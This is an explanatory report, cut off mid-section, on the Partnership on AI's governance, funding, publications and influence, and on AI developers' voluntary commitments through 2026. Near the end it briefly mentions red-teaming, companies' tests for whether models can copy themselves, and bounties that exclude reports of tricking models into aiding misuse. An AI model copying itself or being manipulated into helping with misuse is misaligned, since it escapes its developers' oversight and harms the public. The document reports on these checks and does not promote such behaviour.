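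The companies announced the Partnership on 28 September. According to the press release in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), it would do research, publish it under an open licence, and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability. It did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) reported that the founders would also publish details of all their discussions and meetings. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought one aim was to calm public fears about AI. Chemical makers had a similar aim after Bhopal, but the AI companies acted before any comparable disaster.

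Apple joined in January 2017, when the Partnership named its first full board. The board had six company researchers and six outsiders, who included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the economist Jason Furman, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

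### Who paid and who decided

The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that the by-laws give companies and non-profits equal numbers of board seats. The board approves the overall strategy and admits new members, but it does not decide what individual projects conclude. This rule is meant to stop the founders from blocking findings that might hurt their profits.

Membership grew quickly. Nearly two dozen organisations joined in one batch in 2017, according to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017). The Partnership on AI's *Research, Publications & Initiatives* later listed 61 non-profits, 19 academic institutions and 20 companies. They included Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had resigned from GNI in 2013, as VentureBeat (2020) reported.

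Companies were a fifth of the members but provided much of the money. The founders gave multi-year grants, and every company that joined made an annual contribution. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) reported that the Partnership had projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 corporate members. Charitable foundations provided some of the money, so the companies' contributions would have averaged less than about $350,000 each. The companies' main gifts came without conditions, so a company could not pay for a particular project or conclusion, though it could stop giving altogether.

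Members made no legally binding promises, as The Verge (2018) noted. They agreed to "believe in and endeavor to uphold" the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, a list of principles. One of these committed them to opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights, according to BetaNews' *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI*. But nobody was responsible for deciding whether a member's product violated human rights. The Partnership had copied GNI's mixture of companies and campaigners but not its outside assessments.

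### How advice was supposed to change companies

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's first executive director, described its methods to Congress in April 2018 (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). Members could join working groups on subjects such as safety or the effect of AI on jobs, each led by one person from a company and one from a non-profit. Lyons said the Partnership would look for topics "ripe for consensus" but would also take on harder ones. She acknowledged that campaign groups found it difficult to take part fully because much of the work was voluntary, and said a programme to support them was in preparation.

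The *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) sets out the theory behind the Partnership's work. Researchers, engineers and product managers most directly control how companies build AI, but they may know little about the people it affects. By working with those people and with outside experts, they can learn what to change and take the lessons back to their employers. Lyons hoped for a "race-to-the-top in moral leadership".

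A later account, the Partnership on AI's *How We Work*, adds more steps. After members have discussed a problem and the Partnership has published its advice, some organisations pilot the advice. Each reviews its current practice, chooses systems to improve, and reports what happened. The Partnership uses the results to produce templates for others and promises regular public reports with case studies of progress.

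This could work well when engineers don't know about a better method, or when the method costs little. It includes no step for a company that understands the advice and decides not to follow it. The public would also learn from case studies of progress which companies had changed, but not necessarily which had not.

### Ten requirements for tools that predict crime

The Partnership's most substantial early publication was about courts. Many American judges use risk-assessment tools, which are statistical programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. A Californian law known as S.B. 10 would have abolished cash bail and made these tools part of the decision to hold people before trial. The Partnership's staff and some 30 to 40 member organisations responded with the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal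 Justice System*, published in April 2019. It sets ten minimum requirements:

1. **The data must measure the right thing.** Courts have records of arrests, not of crimes. Police are much more likely to arrest black Americans than white Americans for possessing marijuana, though both use it at similar rates.
2. **Developers must measure and reduce bias.** Leaving race out of the data is not enough, because other facts, such as whether a defendant's friends have been arrested, can stand in for it.
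3. **Different risks need different scores.** Missing a court date is not the same as committing a crime.
4. **Users must be able to understand the predictions.** A judge might assume that the top level of a five-point scale means a risk above 80 per cent. With one tool, only 35 per cent of defendants at that level missed trial or were arrested again.
5. **Each prediction must come with a measure of its uncertainty.**
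6. **Judges, lawyers and clerks must have training** in what the tools can and cannot do.
7. **Policymakers must make the policy choices,** such as how high a risk justifies detention.
8. **Researchers must be able to examine the design and the data.**
9. **Courts must keep records** that let defendants check and challenge their scores.
10. **Each jurisdiction must publish independent audits** of the tools it uses.

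Reducing bias is hard because reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose a tool labels people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those labelled low risk, so the labels mean the same thing in each. The tool labels 50 people high risk in group A and 20 in group B. In group A, 60 people do not reoffend, and 20 of them (33 per cent) were labelled high risk. In group B, 72 people do not reoffend, and 8 of them (11 per cent) were labelled high risk. People who do not reoffend are therefore three times as likely to be labelled high risk in group A as in group B. Equalising these error rates would generally make the labels mean different things in the two groups.

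The Partnership concluded that no existing tool would meet proper standards on all ten points. Its *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019) advised governments either to avoid the tools in decisions to lock people up or to find ways to meet the requirements. Almost all the experts the Partnership consulted agreed that the tools were not ready to justify detention without an individual hearing, but they disagreed about whether any tool ever could be.

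Both sides in the argument over risk assessment welcomed the report. An analyst at Upturn, a group critical of the tools, said that to its knowledge no American jurisdiction was close to meeting the report's requirements. Arnold Ventures, a leading supporter of the tools, endorsed the principles four days after publication but continued to defend "validated, evidence-based risk assessments" (Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019)). Both could welcome the report partly because it let governments choose between abandoning the tools and improving them. It also did not assess how particular jurisdictions used the tools, according to VentureBeat, so no court had to explain its use of them.

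S.B. 10 had already been on hold for three months when the report came out, so the report did not stop it. The law was suspended in January 2019, when a repeal measure funded by the bail-bond industry qualified for the 2020 ballot.

### PATTERN, facial recognition and other early work

The Partnership was blunter the following year. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the US attorney general, William Barr, told federal prisons how to choose inmates for transfer to home confinement. One factor was an inmate's score on PATTERN, a tool the government had developed under a 2018 prison-reform law to predict reoffending. Inmates who scored above "minimum" risk would not get priority.

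The Partnership on AI's *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* objected that PATTERN predicted arrests of any kind, including for minor offences, and that nobody had tested it on people sent home early in a pandemic. PATTERN also gave too little weight to health, since a young prisoner with lung disease and a record of petty crime could lose priority for early release to a healthier one. An earlier version of PATTERN had rated 30 per cent of white men as minimum risk, but only 7 per cent of black men.

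The Partnership's staff and research fellows wrote this statement, but not on behalf of any member. On 6 April, the ACLU and other groups made the same argument, asking Barr to withdraw his memo and stop the use of PATTERN for these decisions (ACLU's *Coalition letter on the use of the PATTERN risk assessment* (2020)). The Partnership's later account, *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*, called the paper timely but reported no change in government policy.

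Its publications for companies were gentler. A September 2019 framework on collaboration between people and AI helps users think through the main features of systems people work alongside, and illustrates them with case studies. A companion review covers 78 articles on whether and when people trust AI. The Partnership also released SafeLife, a simulated world in which researchers can test whether an AI system achieves its goal without unwanted side effects.

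In February 2020 the Partnership published an interactive guide to facial recognition. The guide explains how the systems work so that policymakers and the public can judge their effects, but the Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Several members were campaigning for bans, while two of the founders, Amazon and Microsoft, were among its best-known suppliers.

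Apart from its work on media and on documenting AI systems, the Partnership therefore made its firmest demands of governments. It asked courts to audit their tools, prisons to stop using one, and immigration authorities to make it easier for AI experts to get visas. None of these demands required its corporate members to give up a product, and easier visas would have helped them recruit.

### The charge of ethics washing

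Critics use the term "ethics washing" for talk about ethics that companies promote to avoid binding rules. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership, made this charge in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame distinguished between no law, a mild law that requires technical adjustments, and a law that restricts or bans a technology. Ochigame argued that the industry could accept the first two, and that it made the third look unnecessary by treating AI's problems as matters of bias and good practice.

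In November 2018, the Partnership's staff invited academic members to contribute to a statement for the Californian body that would carry out S.B. 10. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated risk assessment as a technical problem that better data could solve. Their own research had led them to oppose the tools entirely. The staff then added to the draft that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a risk score alone. Ochigame called this a meek concession, and an easy one, because none of the big companies in the Partnership sold such tools.

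The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, shared some of these doubts. David Siegel, the co-chair of a hedge fund, had written to him proposing a regulator for search and social media companies modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' private regulator. Ito replied that he was wary of self-regulation and complained that people in the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say". Siegel answered that FINRA was "not an industry group" and was only paid for by industry. The distinction was fair, because FINRA has legal powers and a public supervisor, and the Partnership had neither. Despite Ito's doubts, the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

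The charge is partly right about motives, because the founders' fear of regulation had appeared in print before the Partnership had a name. The S.B. 10 statement is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to lobby "policymaking bodies", because staff told members there was "room to impact this legislation". Lyons had given Congress a looser version of the promise, saying that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation but would be a resource to policymakers.

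It is less convincing about the content of the finished report, which went well beyond technical fixes. The report suggested that governments could stop using the tools in decisions to detain people, and urged them to compare the tools with other reforms, not only with the existing system. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote that no non-profit had "any power" in the Partnership, but non-profits held half the board seats, including one held by the ACLU. Membership did not silence them either. The ACLU, Amnesty and EFF all supported bans on facial recognition while they were members, and another member, a free-speech group, titled its report on AI policy *Governance with teeth* (ARTICLE 19, 2019).

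There is also little sign that the Partnership prevented laws. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville all banned facial recognition in 2019, three years after the Partnership was founded. Microsoft wanted a milder law in Washington state and lobbied for it itself rather than through the Partnership. To show that the Partnership affected legislation, a critic would need to find a bill that lawmakers dropped or weakened because of it.

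### Access Now and Baidu leave

Access Now, the digital-rights group that had welcomed GNI's first assessments, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It had hoped to influence companies, but wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It thought that the role of campaigners was shrinking and that disagreements between members had led to publications it could not use. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

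Lyons told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" as a result of taking part, and gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect faked videos. She also said that work on fairness had influenced how some companies dealt with the subject internally, but she would not name the organisations involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership was not always in the best position to take a stance, and that it decided case by case.

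The letter makes two complaints. The Partnership, with Amazon and Microsoft among its members, was never likely to call for a ban on facial recognition, so its refusal is little evidence of whether it influenced companies in other ways. The complaint that companies had not changed is more serious, but Access Now was reporting its own experience over one year. Lyons's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because entering a contest doesn't show that a company changed a product, and nobody can check a change at an unnamed company. The founders had promised in 2016 to publish details of their discussions, but by 2020 the Partnership rarely disclosed even which members had contributed to a policy paper.

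Baidu, the Chinese search company, had left a few months earlier. It had joined in October 2018 as the first Chinese member, and no other Chinese company followed. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* reports that it blamed high membership fees and its own finances. Lyons said Baidu remained committed to the mission and hoped to return in 2021 (Slashdot, 2020). The fees are a weak explanation, because a contribution of $350,000 would have been about 0.002 per cent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Outside experts pointed to the growing tension between the United States and China. Baidu lost very little by leaving, because the Partnership had nothing comparable to GIFCT's database of terrorist videos.

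### Consensus or commercial interest?

Access Now blamed a lack of consensus for the Partnership's weak publications, and Lyons agreed that consensus was slow to reach. But the Partnership did not need every member's approval to publish. It described its decisions as independent, and staff published the statement on PATTERN in their own name. The report on courts recorded a disagreement between members.

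Commercial interest fits the record at least as well. The Partnership took a firm position on pretrial risk assessment tools, which none of the big companies sold, even though members disagreed about the future of risk assessment. It took no position on facial recognition, where two founders had products to protect. Lyons also told VentureBeat that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies, though it had started a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely.

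A handful of cases cannot completely separate the two explanations. Almost everyone agreed that existing risk assessment tools were inadequate and the disagreement was about possible future tools, whereas members disagreed about what to do immediately on facial recognition. The founders may also never have objected, and the staff may have avoided subjects that might divide the membership. But a body that depends on voluntary contributions has reason to be careful about its contributors' products, even if nobody asks it to be.

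In June 2020, during mass protests against racism and police violence, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition technology to American police. They had belonged to the Partnership for almost four years, and its neutral guide had been out for four months. The timing suggests that public pressure influenced them more than the Partnership did.

### What a fair test would have needed

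The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2020* picked out "successes in consensus-building, alignment, and collaboration". These describe how well members worked together. To find out whether companies behaved differently, the Partnership would have had to choose a few specific practices in advance and record which members already followed them. One such practice might be measuring a product's error rates for different racial groups and publishing them before selling it.

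A rise among members would still have proved little without similar companies to compare them with. Because companies joined in waves, a researcher could have compared those that joined in 2017 with those about to join, which were probably about as keen. With so few companies, the result would still have been uncertain, so the researcher would also have wanted to ask the engineers why they changed a product and to see the documents they had used.

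None of this needed legal powers, but companies did have to let outsiders see their records and publish their names. The Partnership asked much the same of courts in its requirement for independent audits. The public progress reports it later planned would supply part of the evidence. Some of its practices, particularly on media and documentation, were specific enough for outsiders to look for them in companies' products.

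## Which Partnership on AI practices companies took up, 2019 to 2026

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted a rule that people who label data for its models must earn at least a living wage. It based the rule on advice from the Partnership on AI, and this is the best publicly documented case of a company changing its practices on the Partnership's advice. More organisations signed up to the Partnership's guidance on AI-generated images and video, and journalists have since tested whether the largest social media platforms label such material.

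### Pay and conditions for data workers

AI developers pay people to label images, clean data and judge a model's answers. Many of these workers live far from the companies they serve and have few legal protections. In 2021 the Partnership published a white paper on how developers' choices affect the workers. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes how the Partnership then worked with DeepMind to turn its advice into company rules.

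They condensed the white paper into two pages with five guidelines. A research team should pay more than the local living wage, test the task on a small group, choose suitable workers, give them clear instructions and keep in regular contact with them. DeepMind also banned unexplained mass rejections, in which a client refuses a large batch of work and the workers may lose their pay. Each team must submit its plan to reviewers from DeepMind's ethics, legal, security and data staff. The reviewers can allow exceptions to some guidelines, but never to the living wage or to the workers' right to contact the researchers about problems.

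The rules were awkward to apply. Some online platforms that supply workers revealed only a worker's country. If a living wage is $6 an hour in the capital and $3 in the countryside, a national rate of $4 underpays everyone in the capital. Some platforms also made it difficult to exchange messages with workers or rehire them.

Some researchers worried about the extra cost and time, but DeepMind's managers expected the rules to save money in the long run by producing better data. The company was also unusually easy to persuade because it had been looking for this kind of guidance and already had an ethics committee for experiments on people.

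The Partnership worked inside DeepMind and interviewed the research teams that first tried the rules, so the case study is better evidence than a company's announcement. But the Partnership had helped to write the rules, and Jindal acknowledged that it was "not positioned to audit" developers. Jindal also thought it was too early to assess the effect on workers, and still hoped to hear from them. Paterson and Hawkins, who had led the project at DeepMind, published *Best practices for data enrichment* (2022) on the same day as the case study. They wrote that the changes had "enhanced the experience of the people involved", but gave no figures.

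The Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* claims OpenAI's commitment to follow the guidelines when developing GPT-4 as a second success. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, says the company's data workers can refuse unpleasant tasks and raise objections. But the company promises them a "market wage", which can be well below a living wage where many people compete for the work.

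There is little sign that the practice spread much further. The consultancy BSR examined the subject with the Partnership and found that companies' awareness and good practice were "still nascent", according to CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn’t Know About*. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found that the 13 developers it covers had published no research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing. A possible reason is that developers often give low priority to disclosures about matters such as labour unless disclosure helps to sell a product or satisfy a regulator, according to interviews for *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025).

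### Publishing research and documenting systems

The Partnership also advised researchers on how to publish work that others might misuse. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more about their work, including how much computing power they used, and discuss the work's possible consequences. Research managers should review those consequences earlier and commend staff who spot problems. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for judging a paper's risks.

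A year later Meta released OPT-175B, a large language model. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta AI said it was following the Partnership's guidelines and advice from the US standards agency NIST. It published its development notes, including a daily log of the training, and disclosed how much computing power it had used. It offered the full model to researchers under a non-commercial licence.

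Outsiders could confirm the disclosures by reading them. Susan Zhang, one of the lead researchers, also credited the Partnership on AI's advice in its *Recommendations in Practice*. It is less clear how much difference the advice made, because Meta presented the release as part of an existing commitment to open science. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a company follows the recommendations that apply internally, such as reviewing the consequences of research early.

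Openness of this kind has since declined. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several tests harder and added new companies. But OpenAI and Google, which both belong to the Partnership, have also stopped disclosing the size and training time of several of their largest models, as has Anthropic, according to a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index by Secure Privacy, a software vendor.

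ABOUT ML, a Partnership project on documentation, had less visible success with large developers. Its 2021 reference document explains how to record where a system's data came from, what the system is for, how its makers tested it and where it may fail. The Partnership tried the method with three organisations, none of them a leading AI developer: the United Nations' humanitarian office, the accounting-software company Intuit, and Biologit, which makes drug-safety monitoring software.

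Many others were working on the same problem. The US digital-rights group CDT (2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways to document AI systems and 21 studies of how documentation works in practice. It is therefore hard to tell whether ABOUT ML contributed to the good model descriptions that companies publish today. The project may have had more influence on officials. The White House cited it in the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's timeline of its first ten years.

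### The AI Incident Database

The Partnership launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, which collects public reports of harm involving AI. It resembles INPO's exchange of lessons between nuclear plants, except that anyone can read the entries. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started the database with the Partnership's help. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it, according to the database.

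*AI Incident Database*, an undated NIST presentation, gives the database's size as 6,173 reports. The number of incidents is smaller because several news articles may describe the same event. The AI Index counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Secure Privacy. More people were using AI and journalists were paying more attention to it, so this 55 per cent rise does not show that AI became more dangerous.

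Outsiders use the database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts its yearly totals, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts its entries by cause and type of harm. In an essay for the AI Incident Database, McGregor says that the Guardian relied on the database's analysis for a report on deepfake fraud and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew on it for a common way of reporting incidents.

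These users are researchers, journalists and officials, but the database was also meant to help developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes. That benefit would be hard to detect, because developers can read the database without telling anyone. The database also misses most of what companies learn privately. Only 2 per cent of the incidents in MIT's analysis happened before a system's release, whereas INPO's members also tell each other about equipment failures and errors that never harmed the public.

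Like other resources that are free to everyone, the database is hard to fund. Its managers have started a one-year trial in which a few AI safety and compliance companies, led by Trustible, become partners. In return, the partners get early access to data and a say in the database's development (AI Incident Database).

### Guidance for releasing AI models

In October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the Partnership published guidance for developers of foundation models. These are AI models trained on broad data that people can put to many uses, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sorts them into three tiers:

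- **Specialised models** do a narrow task with little potential for harm, such as generating music.
- **Advanced models** include chatbots, image generators and some scientific models.
- **Frontier models** are general-purpose systems well beyond the current state of the art.

It also distinguishes four kinds of release: letting anyone download the model, offering it only through a service the developer controls, sharing it for research, and keeping it in-house with a few outside testers. On the Partnership's website, a developer selects a tier and a kind of release and gets a list of baseline practices and more demanding optional ones. The maker of a downloadable music generator, for instance, should test it for new risks, publish its main "ingredients" and pay data workers more than a living wage.

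The Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) gives more cautious advice for frontier models. It recommends that developers release them in stages and restrict access until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. A developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it.

Staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the consultations, but this did not commit their employers to following the resulting guidance. The Partnership counted more than ten endorsements in 2023, and three cases in which members cited the guidance in their own work. The Partnership's announcement (Partnership on AI, 2023) included messages of support from eight people, all of whom served on its board, committees or working groups.

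Since then, the Partnership has checked some of what companies do. Its 2026 transparency report follows up the part of the guidance on what developers should tell the public about a model's effects after release. Two of the Partnership's staff reviewed more than 150 papers, websites and other documents, and divided four broad practices into 19 activities (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The table gives their ratings of progress between 2025 and 2026.

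| Practice | Leading developers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate* |
| Support and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and breaches of policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Share feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

*The Partnership gives both ratings in different places.

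The report found that the public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common most kinds of harm are. Developers do report sexual images of children, as American law requires of online services that become aware of them. The Partnership on AI found no comparable information on how often people misuse models in other ways.

The ratings do not show whether the Partnership caused the progress. Seven of the 13 developers were members, going by the list in the Partnership's report on 2025 (Partnership on AI). Comparing those seven with the other six would have been a simple, if rough, test of the Partnership's influence, but the published summary compares leaders with laggards.

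### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership has done its most extensive work on synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound generated or altered with AI. It set up a committee on the subject in 2019, and in 2020 it published 12 principles for labelling manipulated media. In February 2023 it launched a fuller framework for companies that build the tools, people who create content with them, and platforms and publishers that distribute it. The framework includes guidance on getting people's consent and telling audiences when AI has made or changed something.

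Ten organisations supported the framework at its launch, and the number later rose to 18, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Supporters had to write a case study of how they applied it, which is a little more than the Partnership's members usually take on.

The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* lists 16 case studies. Contributors include Adobe, the BBC, the dating company Bumble and the child-protection group Thorn. The Partnership wrote one study, and a group of researchers wrote another. Google and two non-profits, Meedan and Code for Africa, added the last three in 2025.

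An organisation that writes a case study has to compare at least some of its work with the framework. But it chooses its own example, and some examples provide little information about compliance. For example, Meedan worked with three groups in South Asia that used its software to identify AI-altered content in harmful posts about gender. Its main conclusion was that social media companies should share more data with researchers and work more closely with local groups (Partnership on AI). That is useful advice, but it doesn't show whether those companies label AI-generated images.

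### How content credentials work

Many companies want to produce these labels automatically, using content credentials. These are signed data attached to an image, video or sound file that record how the file was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, writes the technical standard for them.

The Partnership claims in its timeline that members "envisioned" C2PA at a meeting in 2019 and that their conversations inspired its creation. This is plausible, because Microsoft had co-founded the Partnership, the BBC was working with it on media that year, and both helped set up C2PA in 2021. But C2PA also brought together two existing projects, one led by Adobe and the other by a group that included Microsoft and the BBC. These companies might well have worked together without the Partnership, though it may have helped them do so sooner by introducing people to each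 other.

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, OpenAI's software writes a short record that an AI model made the picture. It adds a cryptographic hash, or exact fingerprint, of the picture to the record, signs the record with a secret key, and stores it in the picture's file.

When the user posts the picture on LinkedIn, the site's software checks the signature to find out who made the record. It recalculates the hash to confirm that the picture hasn't changed, then reads the record and displays a label. The credential shows where the file came from, but not whether the picture is misleading.

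The information can get lost at several points. Some AI tools never add it, and people who want to deceive others can choose those tools. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and apps may discard the record when they compress a picture. The platform may not recognise the format, or may recognise it but not show users the information. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps to run C2PA, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that platforms sometimes used the data only internally.

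### Two audits of the labels

Indicator tested the system in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, with 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings, and Google and LinkedIn did not reply.

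In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained why many of the failures occurred. OpenAI and Google use different versions of C2PA credentials, while Meta marks its images with an older kind of photo metadata that IPTC designed. Platforms differ in which of these they can read.

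| | OpenAI files | Google files | Meta files |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Missed |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Missed | Labelled |
| Instagram | Apparently missed | Apparently missed | Some labelled |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three companies, which would give a score of 67 per cent if the test used equal numbers from each company. If both sites could read all three formats, they would probably have labelled nearly everything. IPTC recommends that AI tools add both kinds of data. Meta has less excuse than most for the mismatch, because it sits on C2PA's steering committee but does not seem to add C2PA credentials to images from its own AI website.

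Four of the five platforms belong to companies that support the Partnership's framework: YouTube (Google), Instagram (Meta), LinkedIn (Microsoft) and TikTok. Pinterest does not support it, but came first in the first audit and tied for first in the second. The audits provide no evidence that signing the framework led a company to label more, but five platforms are too few to conclude that it made no difference, and its supporters might have done even worse without it.

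Nobody has shown that the labels reduce deception either, and patchy labelling may even cause some, because users may assume that unlabelled pictures are real. In a feed of 1,000 pictures, 300 of them AI-generated, a site that labelled 67 per cent of the AI-generated pictures would miss 99, so about 12 per cent of the unlabelled pictures would be AI-generated. At Instagram's rate, the site would label about 43, and the share would rise to 27 per cent.

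Labelling may now improve faster, but the Partnership will find it harder to claim credit. By March 2026, California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam had all approved labelling rules or were about to bring them into force. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that its results confirmed that these companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". His claim is too sweeping, since most of the platforms had improved within five months, though the approaching laws may have helped.

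### A plan to measure progress

After the first audit, Claire Leibowicz, who leads the Partnership's work on media, said it proved the need for "rigorous verification". The Partnership has since announced two projects that could help provide it. The first, the Global AI Progress Hub, launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026, is a website where organisations will report their work on responsible AI and its results. The public will get access in spring 2027. The second, a yearly report called *Measures of Progress*, will then assess whether this work is producing results.

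The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field had plenty of principles but lacked "proof" (Partnership on AI (2026)). Speakers at its Geneva meeting similarly complained that companies had applied the United Nations' principles on business and human rights unevenly, even after committing to them (Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026)).

The hub will rely on organisations' own accounts, and contributing is voluntary. The Partnership named two early contributors, neither of which develops frontier models: BBC StoryWorks, a content studio that had made a series with the Partnership, and a project at New America, a think tank.

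The yearly report's value will therefore depend on how far it goes beyond the hub. The Partnership describes the report as independent, and a working group that includes outsiders will guide its methods. But the Partnership will manage the project, its members are helping to pay for it, and companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue in 2025. The report would be more convincing if it named companies that fell short and included tests they could not prepare for. Indicator ran both of its audits in a few weeks using ordinary accounts, and the Partnership could test much of its media guidance the same way.

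## Joint promises by AI developers and how well they were kept, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2024, leading AI developers also made four sets of joint promises outside the Partnership on AI, covering the release of language models, general safety measures, fake election material and severe risks. Most of the largest developers published the documents they had promised, but outsiders could seldom check whether they kept their other promises. Since then, lawmakers have turned some of the promises into legal duties, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fall behind.

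### Advice from three developers, 2022

On 2 June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published a page of advice for companies that offer large language models. *Joint recommendation for language model deployment* first advises developers to forbid harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and to enforce the ban with filters, monitoring or limits on how much a customer can use. Its second part advises them to test their models and document the weaknesses they cannot remove. The third advises them to publish what they learn about misuse, consult widely, and treat the people who label data with respect, for instance by letting them turn down a task.

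OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) called the advice "preliminary", and the three companies hoped other developers would adopt it. They did not ask anyone to sign it or report on whether they followed it, so nobody could tell which other developers did. Much of it was in a developer's own interest, since a service that spammers and fraudsters use freely will soon lose other customers.

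### The White House commitments, 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

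1. attack their own models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming, with help from outside experts;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
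8. use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the third promise is important for safety.

Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so they did not cover a new model about as capable as GPT-4. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did.

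The second promise included setting up or joining a forum for shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, that same month.

A year after the companies made their promises, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders to report flaws, but not for reports of ways to trick a model into helping with misuse. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for a related ability, carrying out cyberattacks without human help.

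A company could test a model poorly and still be marked on a checklist as having kept its promise to test. An OpenAI whistleblower told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

### Scoring sixteen companies

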